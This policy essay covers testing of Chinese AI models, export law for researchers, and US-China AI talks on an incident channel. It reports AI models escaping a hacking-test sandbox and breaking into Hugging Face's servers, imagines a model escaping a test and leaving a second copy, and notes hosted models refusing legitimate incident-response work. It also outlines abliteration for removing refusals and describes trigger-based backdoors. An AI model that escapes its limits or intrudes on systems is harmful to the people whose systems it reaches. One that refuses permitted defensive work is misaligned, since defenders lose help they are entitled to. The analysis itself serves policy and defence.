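### When users can remove the safeguards

The combined rule has a serious problem with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing.

An even cheaper method is called abliteration. A model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, and Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that in many models, refusal depends largely on a single pattern in those numbers. Someone with the weights can find the pattern by comparing the numbers for harmful prompts with those for harmless ones, then edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. The model keeps most of its other abilities.

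In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It left the model's built-in safeguards in place for all its tests. For an entry decision, testers should remove those safeguards before measuring what the model can do, because a determined attacker would remove them. They should also try training the model further on hacking or biology, since an attacker might do that too.

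If testers assume that users will remove the safeguards, the combined rule would in effect judge open-weight models on capability alone. An open-weight model with Mythos-level hacking skill could not pass, however well its developer had trained it to refuse. A hosted model with the same skill could pass, because customers can't remove its filters. This difference is reasonable because the dangers differ. But the rule would also apply to American open models, and it would favor companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that keep their best weights private. Anthropic supports compulsory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

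Open weights do have a large advantage for testers. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.AI's cooperation, and any other laboratory can check the results using the same weights. The provider of a hosted model can change it the day after the test, or give testers a safer version than customers get. The K3 result is weaker in this respect because the agencies tested the model on Moonshot's service. They would have to repeat some of the tests on the published weights to confirm that the hosted model matches them.

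### Hidden behavior

Safety tests can reveal dangerous behavior in a model but can't rule it out. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could make a model behave well until it sees a particular word or date. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behavior.

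Testers are unlikely to find such a trigger by luck. If one prompt in a million contains it, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1 percent chance of including it. CrowdStrike found the pattern of flaws in the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote because it knew which political topics to try. The chairmen's report from the House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences in Chinese models.

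This is a good reason to keep a model away from power stations and weapons systems even after it passes safety tests, but a weaker reason to keep it out of ordinary businesses. Nobody has found a deliberate trigger in the Chinese models that CAISI tested, and a company can limit the harm by giving a model access only to the systems it needs.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) argues that certifying one model at one moment has little value, because models change and the science of testing them is immature. It proposes certifying developers' procedures and continuous monitoring instead. This is sensible for American companies, whose offices inspectors can visit. It would be much harder to apply to a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, because Beijing would have to let American inspectors in or the company would have to open its records to them.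 For Chinese open-weight models, regulators could more easily monitor the American companies that host them.

### Whether an American tester would be fair

Chinese developers have some grounds for suspicion. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Lutnick would also help decide which Chinese models to restrict. CAISI measures how often models repeat Chinese government narratives, but its reports include no similar test for American government narratives.

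CAISI's technical work looks fairer than the politics around it. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar results, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. CAISI could have left out the last two findings if it simply wanted to help American companies.

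An industry-funded tester would have a different conflict of interest. Hassabis wants AI companies, including Moonshot's competitor Google, to pay most of the costs, though most of the tester's board would be independent. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Nguyen and colleagues would use industry money only for shared testing equipment, not for writing standards.

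Federal supervision might not solve the problem. Hassabis's proposal is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Fortune (2026), the commission is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such a body and oversee it. But the commission's expertise is in financial markets, so it could check the new body's accounts and procedures more easily than the body's judgment about a biological weapons test.

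Mandatory safety testing could hurt small developers of any nationality. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff for a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. A free government test for small developers would help, as would published pass marks, the same private questions for every model, and a right to have a second laboratory repeat a failed test.

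Joint testing would make the results harder to dismiss. Ten governments, including those of the United States and Britain, already share testing methods through an international network. Remler suggests that close partners conduct regular joint assessments and include testers from other countries, such as India, Poland and Taiwan. A finding that Britain and India shared would carry more weight in Brazil than one from Washington alone. It would probably not convince Beijing, especially if Taiwan took part.

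### If China refuses

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asks why foreign companies would submit to American approval. The only incentive in Hassabis's plan is access to the American market. That may be enough for a company like Moonshot, which wants license fees from American cloud companies, but Beijing could forbid Chinese developers from handing over unreleased models.

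A developer's refusal to allow testing before release would matter less for open-weight models, because CAISI can test the weights as soon as they are published. The government could tell American cloud companies to wait for the result before offering the model, which would delay customers by a few weeks. The government would still lose the chance to find a danger before the weights became public, but no American entry rule can guarantee that chance, since a Chinese lab may publish whenever its own government allows.

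For closed Chinese models, a refusal would mean no access to the American market. MacCarthy answers the charge of protectionism by pointing to China's own entry review. That is a fair reply to a complaint from Beijing, but the American rule would be easier to defend if it left out political content and covered only hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

### Accepting each other's tests

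Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the other's test results instead of repeating the tests. American and European drug regulators accept most of each other's factory inspections in this way. They spent years checking each other's inspectors first, and either side can still inspect a factory itself.

An AI version would need an agreed list of dangers, similar test methods and a way to check suspicious results. The two governments could start with hacking and biological weapons, because both have reason to fear criminals and terrorists who get help from AI with either. The shared test would leave out political content, so an American model that passed it would still need Chinese approval for its content. Most American developers also don't want to serve China. Chinese companies would therefore gain more from the arrangement, which would make it hard to persuade Congress to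 accept it.

Sharing test questions would also be difficult. A good biology test reveals which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and neither government would want to give the other that information. Developers who obtained the questions could train their models to pass. Each side would probably have to keep its questions secret and share only its general methods and results.

Testing open-weight models would require less trust between the two countries. If Chinese testers approved a new Kimi model, CAISI could download the same weights and check a sample of the testers' claims with its own private tests. Repeated agreement would give each side a reason to rely on the other's results, and a large discrepancy would show up quickly. Hosted models can't be checked this way unless the developer gives the other country's testers access.

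American law could hinder an agreement on testing. The draft Great American AI Act would create international standards coalitions and bar China from them unless the US Trade Representative certifies that China complies with World Trade Organization rules. This would keep Chinese experts out of the group that writes the standards both countries would need, though it wouldn't forbid a separate agreement on testing.

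MacCarthy would eventually prefer a neutral international agency whose assessments every government would accept. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also proposed an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. His version would be led by the United States and would use access to frontier models and markets to make countries comply. It would therefore not be neutral, and Beijing would have little reason to accept it.

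A neutral agency would need skilled testers, most of whom now work for AI companies, and funding that no single government or company could withdraw. Security would be its biggest problem. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even an American body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Both governments would worry even more about an agency with American and Chinese staff.

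The agency could avoid much of that danger by starting with open-weight models that are already published. It would hold no secret weights and would need no permission from Washington or Beijing. Countries that can't afford their own testers would get a second opinion on Amazon's and Moonshot's models. The agency would still have to guard its test questions on biology and hacking. It also could not stop a dangerous release, because it would begin work only after the weights were public.

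## Keeping research open under restrictions

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.AI because the weights were public. University laboratories and security teams also depend on being able to test models without the developer's permission, but officials wrote few AI restrictions with them in mind. A rule aimed at a company also affects researchers who use its models, work in its laboratories or publish with its staff. For example, when Anthropic switched off Fable in June, scholars who were studying the model lost access along with everyone else.

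### What American export law exempts

Published information falls outside the export regulations, so an American can send a journal article to a colleague in Beijing without a license. A second exemption covers fundamental research, meaning work whose results the researchers intend to publish. Work can qualify even if no journal accepts the paper, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, and a large share of academic research does.

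A project can lose the second exemption through its contract. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that the exemption applies only if they have not accepted a sponsor or government veto over publication or restrictions on team members' citizenship. A university that agrees to keep Chinese citizens off a project at a sponsor's request may therefore need licenses for its Indian and Iranian students. Sponsors can still check a draft for patentable ideas or their own confidential information, but broader approval rights may endanger the exemption, according to Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research*.

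Research that loses the exemption doesn't automatically need a license. The ordinary rules then apply, and whether they require a license depends on the technology and the country. Much of machine learning needs no license even for China, but a professor may need a lawyer to confirm that.

The exemption also protects what researchers discover much better than what they use. It doesn't cover controlled technology that someone gives them for the research, according to a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security regulations. The University of California warns that even fundamental research may need a license if it involves a confidentiality agreement covering controlled information. The exemption generally doesn't cover equipment either.

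This is a particular problem for AI research because much of it depends on models that companies own. A scholar could freely publish a study of how Fable reasons, but the research exemption wouldn't stop BIS from trying to require a license for the model access the study needs. Unpublished weights that a company lends to a university are also an input, so the exemption doesn't cover them. A university that trains its own model would also lose the exemption for those weights if it decided to sell the model instead of publishing it.

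### A foreign student in an American laboratory

The Bureau of Industry and Security treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Chinese citizen on a student visa begins a doctorate in machine learning at an American university, sharing controlled source code with that student would generally count as an export to China.

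| What the student does | Does someone need a license? |
|---|---|
| Reads published papers and experiments on published weights | No |
| Trains a model with classmates and plans to publish the results | No |
| Studies a chip's controlled design under a confidentiality agreement | Probably |
| Works on a project whose sponsor can veto publication | Only if the technology is controlled for China |
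| Works with a company's unpublished weights as a summer intern | Not under any standing rule since November 2026, but BIS could require one by letter |
| Sends questions to a hosted model | No, unless BIS sends another letter like the one in June |

The university or company has to get the license, not the student. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* notes that sharing controlled information can also be a problem between two foreign researchers on the same project. An Indian student with permission to see a chip design could break the rules by explaining it to a Chinese student.

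According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* guidance, the deemed-export rules don't apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens, so they stop covering a Chinese student who gets a green card. The green card doesn't change what the student knows or who their contacts in China are, so immigration status, though easy for an employer to check, is a poor measure of whether someone will pass on a secret.

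These rules matter because American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained in other countries, according to a count by the research group MacroPolo cited in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born.

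A rule based on nationality is much more disruptive in an AI lab than in most workplaces, because so many of the labs' engineers were born abroad. But Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect when they conclude that a ban on access by foreign nationals locks most of the labs' own engineers out of their best models. Many foreign-born engineers have become citizens or permanent residents. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the June order, which also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, used a definition of foreign national that excludes both groups.

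### What researchers do with a rival's models

Some research requires a model's weights. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, six of them from the Chinese developers Alibaba and 01.AI, and found that refusal depends largely on one pattern inside a model. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run the same experiment on Claude, because its weights are not public.

Open weights also make results easier to reproduce, for the same reasons they help government testers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) lists reproducibility and low cost among the practical advantages that can outweigh a small loss in performance. A university department, for example, can retrain a small Qwen model on its own equipment to read old land records or local dialects.

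Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that adoption is hard to measure, and neither figure separates researchers from companies and hobbyists. Still, a scholar who wants to study the models people modify probably has to study Chinese ones.

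### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known case of Americans needing a Chinese model came from network defense. Between July 9 and 13, 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. They uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved into several groups of servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

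*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The logs were full of real attack commands, which set off the models' safeguards. The staff then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

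On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, with their safeguards weakened so that they would refuse less often. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers, and broke in to get them. American models with strong safeguards wouldn't help Hugging Face investigate the attack.

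David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, took the refusals as proof that safeguards make American models less competitive. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, but the company's own report draws a narrower conclusion. It says the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

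That advice seems right, and a capable open-weight model from any country could fill the role if it didn't refuse the work. Washington may have contributed to the refusals, since the filter Anthropic added to get Fable back on the market also blocked harmless requests more often. That can't be the whole explanation, because Opus refused too.

After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which lets approved security teams use its models for defense. Hugging Face was easy to approve because it was prominent and OpenAI's models had just attacked it, but a small hospital under attack might not finish applying before the attack was over.

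### Limits on collaboration

Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, best known for its ban on importing Chinese AI, would also forbid Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese universities and companies. Unlike export rules, which depend on what information changes hands, the bill would restrict research based on who the partner is. An American professor could break the law by writing a paper about a public dataset with a professor at a Chinese university, even if neither shared anything secret. Congress has not passed the bill.

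A restriction can do a lot of damage even by mistake, as happened in March 2026 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An American foundation runs NeurIPS and must obey American sanctions. The conference's March 23 handbook linked to a government search tool that covers far more organizations than the conference has to exclude, so authors at Huawei and SenseTime appeared to be shut out. Both companies are on a list that stops Americans from investing in them, which has nothing to do with peer review.

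The organizers apologized four days later and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers (The Transmitter, 2026). The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only "Specially Designated Nationals", whose property the government has blocked, and people affiliated with them. The page still attributes the list to the State Department, although the Treasury maintains it. Sanctions law is hard for academics to follow, and uncertainty gives them a reason to exclude too many people.

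The correction didn't undo the damage. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential state-backed body, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). It withdrew travel funding and said it would not count papers accepted by the conference in 2026 when judging scientists' work. In April, *The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, 2026) reported that the association had kept to that position after the apology. Chinese authors had presented more papers than Americans the year before, but some now worried that submitting one could hurt their careers at home.

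Visa rules affect researchers earlier in their careers. A 2020 presidential proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support the Chinese military's use of civilian technology. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, and three months later President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. This unpredictability may deter students deciding where to spend five or six years as much as any particular rule does.

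China also restricts its own researchers. In May 2026, it began requiring people who work on advanced AI at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that some companies asked senior researchers to hand over their passports. By late September, the approval requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

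These approvals are separate from the formal exit rules that took effect on September 15. Under Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026, translated by Sinocism), the commerce ministry and other departments can stop a citizen from leaving if a breach of export or technology-transfer rules may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for the ban. Officials must give written reasons unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

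Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out that the formal rule requires an actual violation, so a person's occupation or employer is not enough. The informal approvals have no such limit and probably affect more researchers. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian, however, told AFP that the formal rule's terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The consultancy TIMEWELL (2026) had found no reported use of the new technology ban by early November.

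### What happened to joint research

Joint American and Chinese work on AI peaked in 2019, according to Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analyzed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years. Zhang told The Wire China that the world's research networks are splitting into one cluster around China and another around the United States.

It is hard to say how much of this decline comes from government restrictions. Joint papers can fall as a share of all papers because Chinese scientists are writing many more with one another. Chinese-led articles made up 40 percent of those the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, twice the 2020 level. China also closed its borders just after the peak because of the pandemic. American chip controls came later, so they can't have started the decline.

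Better evidence comes from the health sciences. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health began investigating American scientists over undisclosed ties to China, and the Justice Department launched its China Initiative against economic espionage. Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared American scientists who had worked with partners in China with similar scientists whose foreign partners were in other countries. The first group became less productive after the investigations began. The comparison accounts for events that affected both groups. The result may not apply to AI, though, where far more of the leading work happens in companies.

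Many people who were never under investigation also became afraid. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022, and 65 percent said they were worried about collaborating with China. The respondents chose to answer, so worried people may be overrepresented. But AI researchers describe similar problems. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that colleagues now wonder whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at a leading American public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

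### A research exception to licenses

If BIS again requires licenses for a hosted model, it could publish an exception letting named researchers at universities and nonprofit laboratories keep using the model, without its most dangerous functions, for work they intend to publish. Sanctions law offers a precedent. In 2003 the Treasury told IEEE, an association of engineers, that it needed a license to edit papers by Iranian authors. Publishers sued, and in December 2004 the Treasury gave general permission for publishing with people in Iran, Cuba and Sudan. The permission excluded those countries' governments but not their universities.

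The obvious objection is that some of China's best engineering universities do defense research, and their civilian departments can pass what they learn to defense researchers. BIS can exclude institutions on the Entity List, which already names several of these universities, but it can't list every professor with a military grant. Limiting the number of questions wouldn't solve the problem either, because distillation can work with a few thousand answers.

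The best reply is that the exception would add little to what China can already get through proxies. It would not force American providers to start serving users in China. It would mainly benefit foreign students in the United States and scholars in countries such as Britain and India. BIS could reasonably exclude from the exception a model like Mythos, whose ordinary answers might themselves be dangerous.

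### Supervised access to closed models

Companies could also let approved outsiders use closed models with fewer refusals, as OpenAI now does for security teams. This would not be enough for researchers who study a model's internals, but they could send their experiments to the provider, which would run them on the weights and return the measurements.

Both arrangements create new ways for information to leak. An approved account is a valuable target for theft, and Hugging Face would have been using one just after an intruder had taken some of its credentials. Detailed measurements can also reveal parts of a model. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered a full layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by analyzing the probabilities OpenAI's service returned.

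Providers can reduce these risks by requiring physical security keys, keeping logs and reviewing measurements before releasing them. But the provider would still decide who gets to study its product, and a researcher who published an embarrassing flaw might not be invited back. An independent panel could choose the researchers and hear complaints instead. Researchers should also get approval before an emergency. These measures would not help a defender who can't send stolen credentials to another company's servers.

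### Permission to download for testing

A government that bans Chinese models could still let laboratories and security teams download them. It could require these users to run the models on isolated machines, forbid them to sell products built on the models, and ask them to report serious flaws to CAISI.

Some companies would call themselves laboratories and use the model in ordinary products, but registration would make this easier to investigate. A hidden trigger could also do harm inside a security team's network, where a model may have access to passwords and unfixed flaws. Isolation would limit that harm. An isolated laboratory is also the safest place to look for hidden triggers. If nobody could legally download Chinese models, only criminals and foreign laboratories would be looking for these triggers.

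A permission that covered only testing wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, whose staff were using GLM-5.2 to investigate a real attack. The permission would also have to cover emergency defense and allow registration afterward. A company could then keep the model installed but disconnected until needed.

### Protection for joint safety work

Governments could protect joint research on a short list of safety topics, but officials would have to agree on the list in their own talks. An American professor could ask BIS whether a project was allowed and get a binding answer by a fixed date. If the researchers stayed within the approved plan, the collaboration itself could not later be grounds for refusing them a grant or a visa.

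Security officials can reply that safety knowledge often helps both sides. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful in both a hospital and a weapons system. The discovery about refusal helped researchers understand safeguards, but it also gave attackers a cheap way to remove them.

That is a good reason to choose topics carefully, but it applies to almost any published safety research, including work that Americans do alone. A joint project gives China an extra advantage only if it passes on something the researchers would not have published. Projects could use models that are already open, publish their methods, and keep functional attack code and biological weapons details out of the shared files. Each side would benefit if the other's models were less likely to break out of a test and attack other people's servers.

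American protection would cover only the American side of a joint project. A Chinese partner from a private lab might still need permission to travel to a meeting. Meeting by video would avoid the travel rules, but Song and Guan advise Chinese companies to consider whether even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. Beijing would also have to give its researchers a written assurance.

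## Talks between Washington and Beijing and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since 2024 and could use those talks to negotiate a list of protected research topics, but they haven't done so yet. In September 2026 they promised to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which is the most practical result of the talks. Neither government has explained how the channel will work.

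### From Geneva to Beijing

President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

At a summit in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, the two presidents did agree that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, but it isn't a treaty, and it covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still analyze the radar data on which a human bases that decision and raise a false alarm. American policy at the time went further by requiring a human in the loop for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

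President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The title of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) promises benefits for workers, farmers and industry. Two days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, but *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina project, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

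### The alert proposal and the Washington summit

In mid-September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). On September 20, he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent described a communication channel, which falls far short of a treaty.

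US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that these controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Excluding them made it harder for either side to trade incident warnings for access to chips. It also left Beijing with less to gain. Chinese officials did not say at first whether they accepted the proposed alert system.

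They accepted within a week, during Xi's visit to Washington. At the White House, Xi called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then published separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both texts announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents.

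The texts differ in small ways. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have fit only the American wording. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government called it AI in its text. The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

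Neither text defines an incident or names the officials who will answer a call. The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On September 28, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said Beijing was ready to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations at the center of AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. A two-country alert line is compatible with both positions, but a larger institution would not be.

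### Shenzhen and the missing November exchange

A person involved on the Chinese side told the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian that officials left the details for November because they had run short of time (*What Will the November China–US AI Dialogue Discuss?*). On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend, and the Foreign Ministry referred the question to another department (Wallstreetcn).

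On November 10, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Xinhua did not report any session of the AI dialogue or any agreement on military AI.

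There is no public evidence that the November exchange took place. On November 24, a photo caption on a commentary in the financial magazine Caixin still described the session as scheduled for that month. Officials could have met privately, and either government could decide to count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. But by early December, neither had published any result or any rules for the channel.

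Bessent announced a different result on television the day after Shenzhen. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. AsiaOne reported all three remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

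The remarks describe two very different commitments. A rule for any military decision would cover a missile-defense gun that fires automatically at incoming rockets, while a rule for major operations would not. "Involved" is also vague, because it could mean that an officer approves every strike or that an officer approves a plan in the morning and lets the machines carry it out. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement remains the firmer commitment until Beijing confirms the new understanding.

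| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Next exchange "by November 2026" | Next exchange "in November 2026" | Agreed; no November session announced |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | No published rules or start date |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says the leaders agreed | Xi called for human control of AI in general | Unconfirmed by Beijing |
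| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it | No public commitment | Planned by one side |

Two military agreements could eventually help. In September the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin promised to discuss nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said their declaration would not force anyone to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). Those talks could extend the Lima principle to the warning systems that inform decisions about using nuclear weapons.

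Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is likely to dominate because they still have to settle tariff cuts and the truce expires on January 10 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government has announced an AI item for the meeting, and Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two leaders could still use their own meeting to name the offices that will run the incident channel.

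### What the channel has to settle

According to Yuyuan Tantian, the main questions officials have to settle are which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what happens if a country doesn't report.

If the reporting threshold is too low, officials will miss useful warnings among the routine ones. Criminals use AI in so many attacks that reporting them all would take up a duty officer's entire time. A workable threshold would cover an AI system that has escaped its operator's control and has reached, or could soon reach, computers in the other country. Governments could add the theft of a dangerous model's weights, since the thief might attack anyone. They would be much less willing to report a theft, because a rival would then learn that the weights were in circulation.

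The warning must come first from the developer, because a government can't report an escape it doesn't know about. OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face intrusion eight days after it ended. California's 2025 law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules generally give network operators four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. If both countries kept those rules, Beijing might hear about an accident in a Chinese lab long before Washington heard about one in California.

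Each government also needs an office that can take calls at any hour. Bessent negotiated the channel, but the Treasury is an odd choice for handling overnight calls about hacked servers. The State Department has a center that exchanges arms-control notices with other governments around the clock, and it could pass AI alerts to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. China could pair a similar desk with its national computer emergency team.

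A good first alert would be short and sent early. The government sending it would give the time of the incident, the internet addresses involved, the known targets and whether the system was still running. It could say that the cause was unknown and promise an update within a few hours. It could withhold the model's weights and design, the test questions and the methods its intelligence agencies use to detect attacks.

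The receiver of an alert should confirm that it is genuine, warn the targets, save their logs and report what it finds. The two governments should also agree that an alert is not an admission of legal responsibility, or lawyers will delay every message.

### A model that escapes its test

Suppose an American lab is testing a model on hacking problems. As in the Hugging Face case, the model uses an unknown software flaw to get out onto the internet. It then breaks into a Chinese electricity company's computers to look for the answers.

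| Hours after escape | What happens | What passes through the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model reaches the internet | Nothing, because nobody has noticed |
| 5 | Engineers find the traffic, stop the model and call the American desk | Nothing yet |
| 6 | The desk confirms that the targets are in China | An alert with times, addresses and a statement that this was a lab accident |
| 7 | The Chinese desk warns the electricity company | Confirmation, and a question about other targets |
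| 12 | The company finds activity that began after the shutdown | Logs showing the new source |
| 14 | The lab finds a second copy of the agent on a rented server and stops it | The server's address and a request to confirm that the attack has ended |

In this example the Americans benefited from their own warning, because they believed they had stopped the attack and could learn otherwise only from the victim's logs. A public statement could also have warned the company, but it would have told criminals which systems were vulnerable.

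Details of the software flaw are the hardest information to share. The electricity company needs to know how the intruder got in, but anyone who learns this can use it to break into American networks. Chinese rules require suppliers to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within two days, and American officials have long worried that Chinese intelligence services see those reports. The American desk could tell the software's maker immediately, tell China which program to disconnect, and withhold the technical details until a fix is ready.

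Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the alert, since a spy agency whose operation had gone wrong could call it a laboratory accident. The alert is more convincing if it arrives before the victim notices the attack and lists targets the victim hasn't found, because a spy agency would rarely disclose those. Even then, the Chinese military might want more evidence, and in the first hours the channel can at most give it a reason to wait.

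An escaped Chinese open-weight model would be harder to handle, because its developer can't switch off a copy that someone else runs on a rented server. The Chinese desk might know only that an attack had begun and which cloud company to ask for help.

### Hotlines that worked and lines that didn't

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after urgent messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Operators tested the link every hour. It used teletype rather than voice because written messages reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think.

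The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American ship, American aircraft took off toward it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't mistake the flight for an intervention. The two countries had already agreed whom to contact and had tested the equipment for almost four years.

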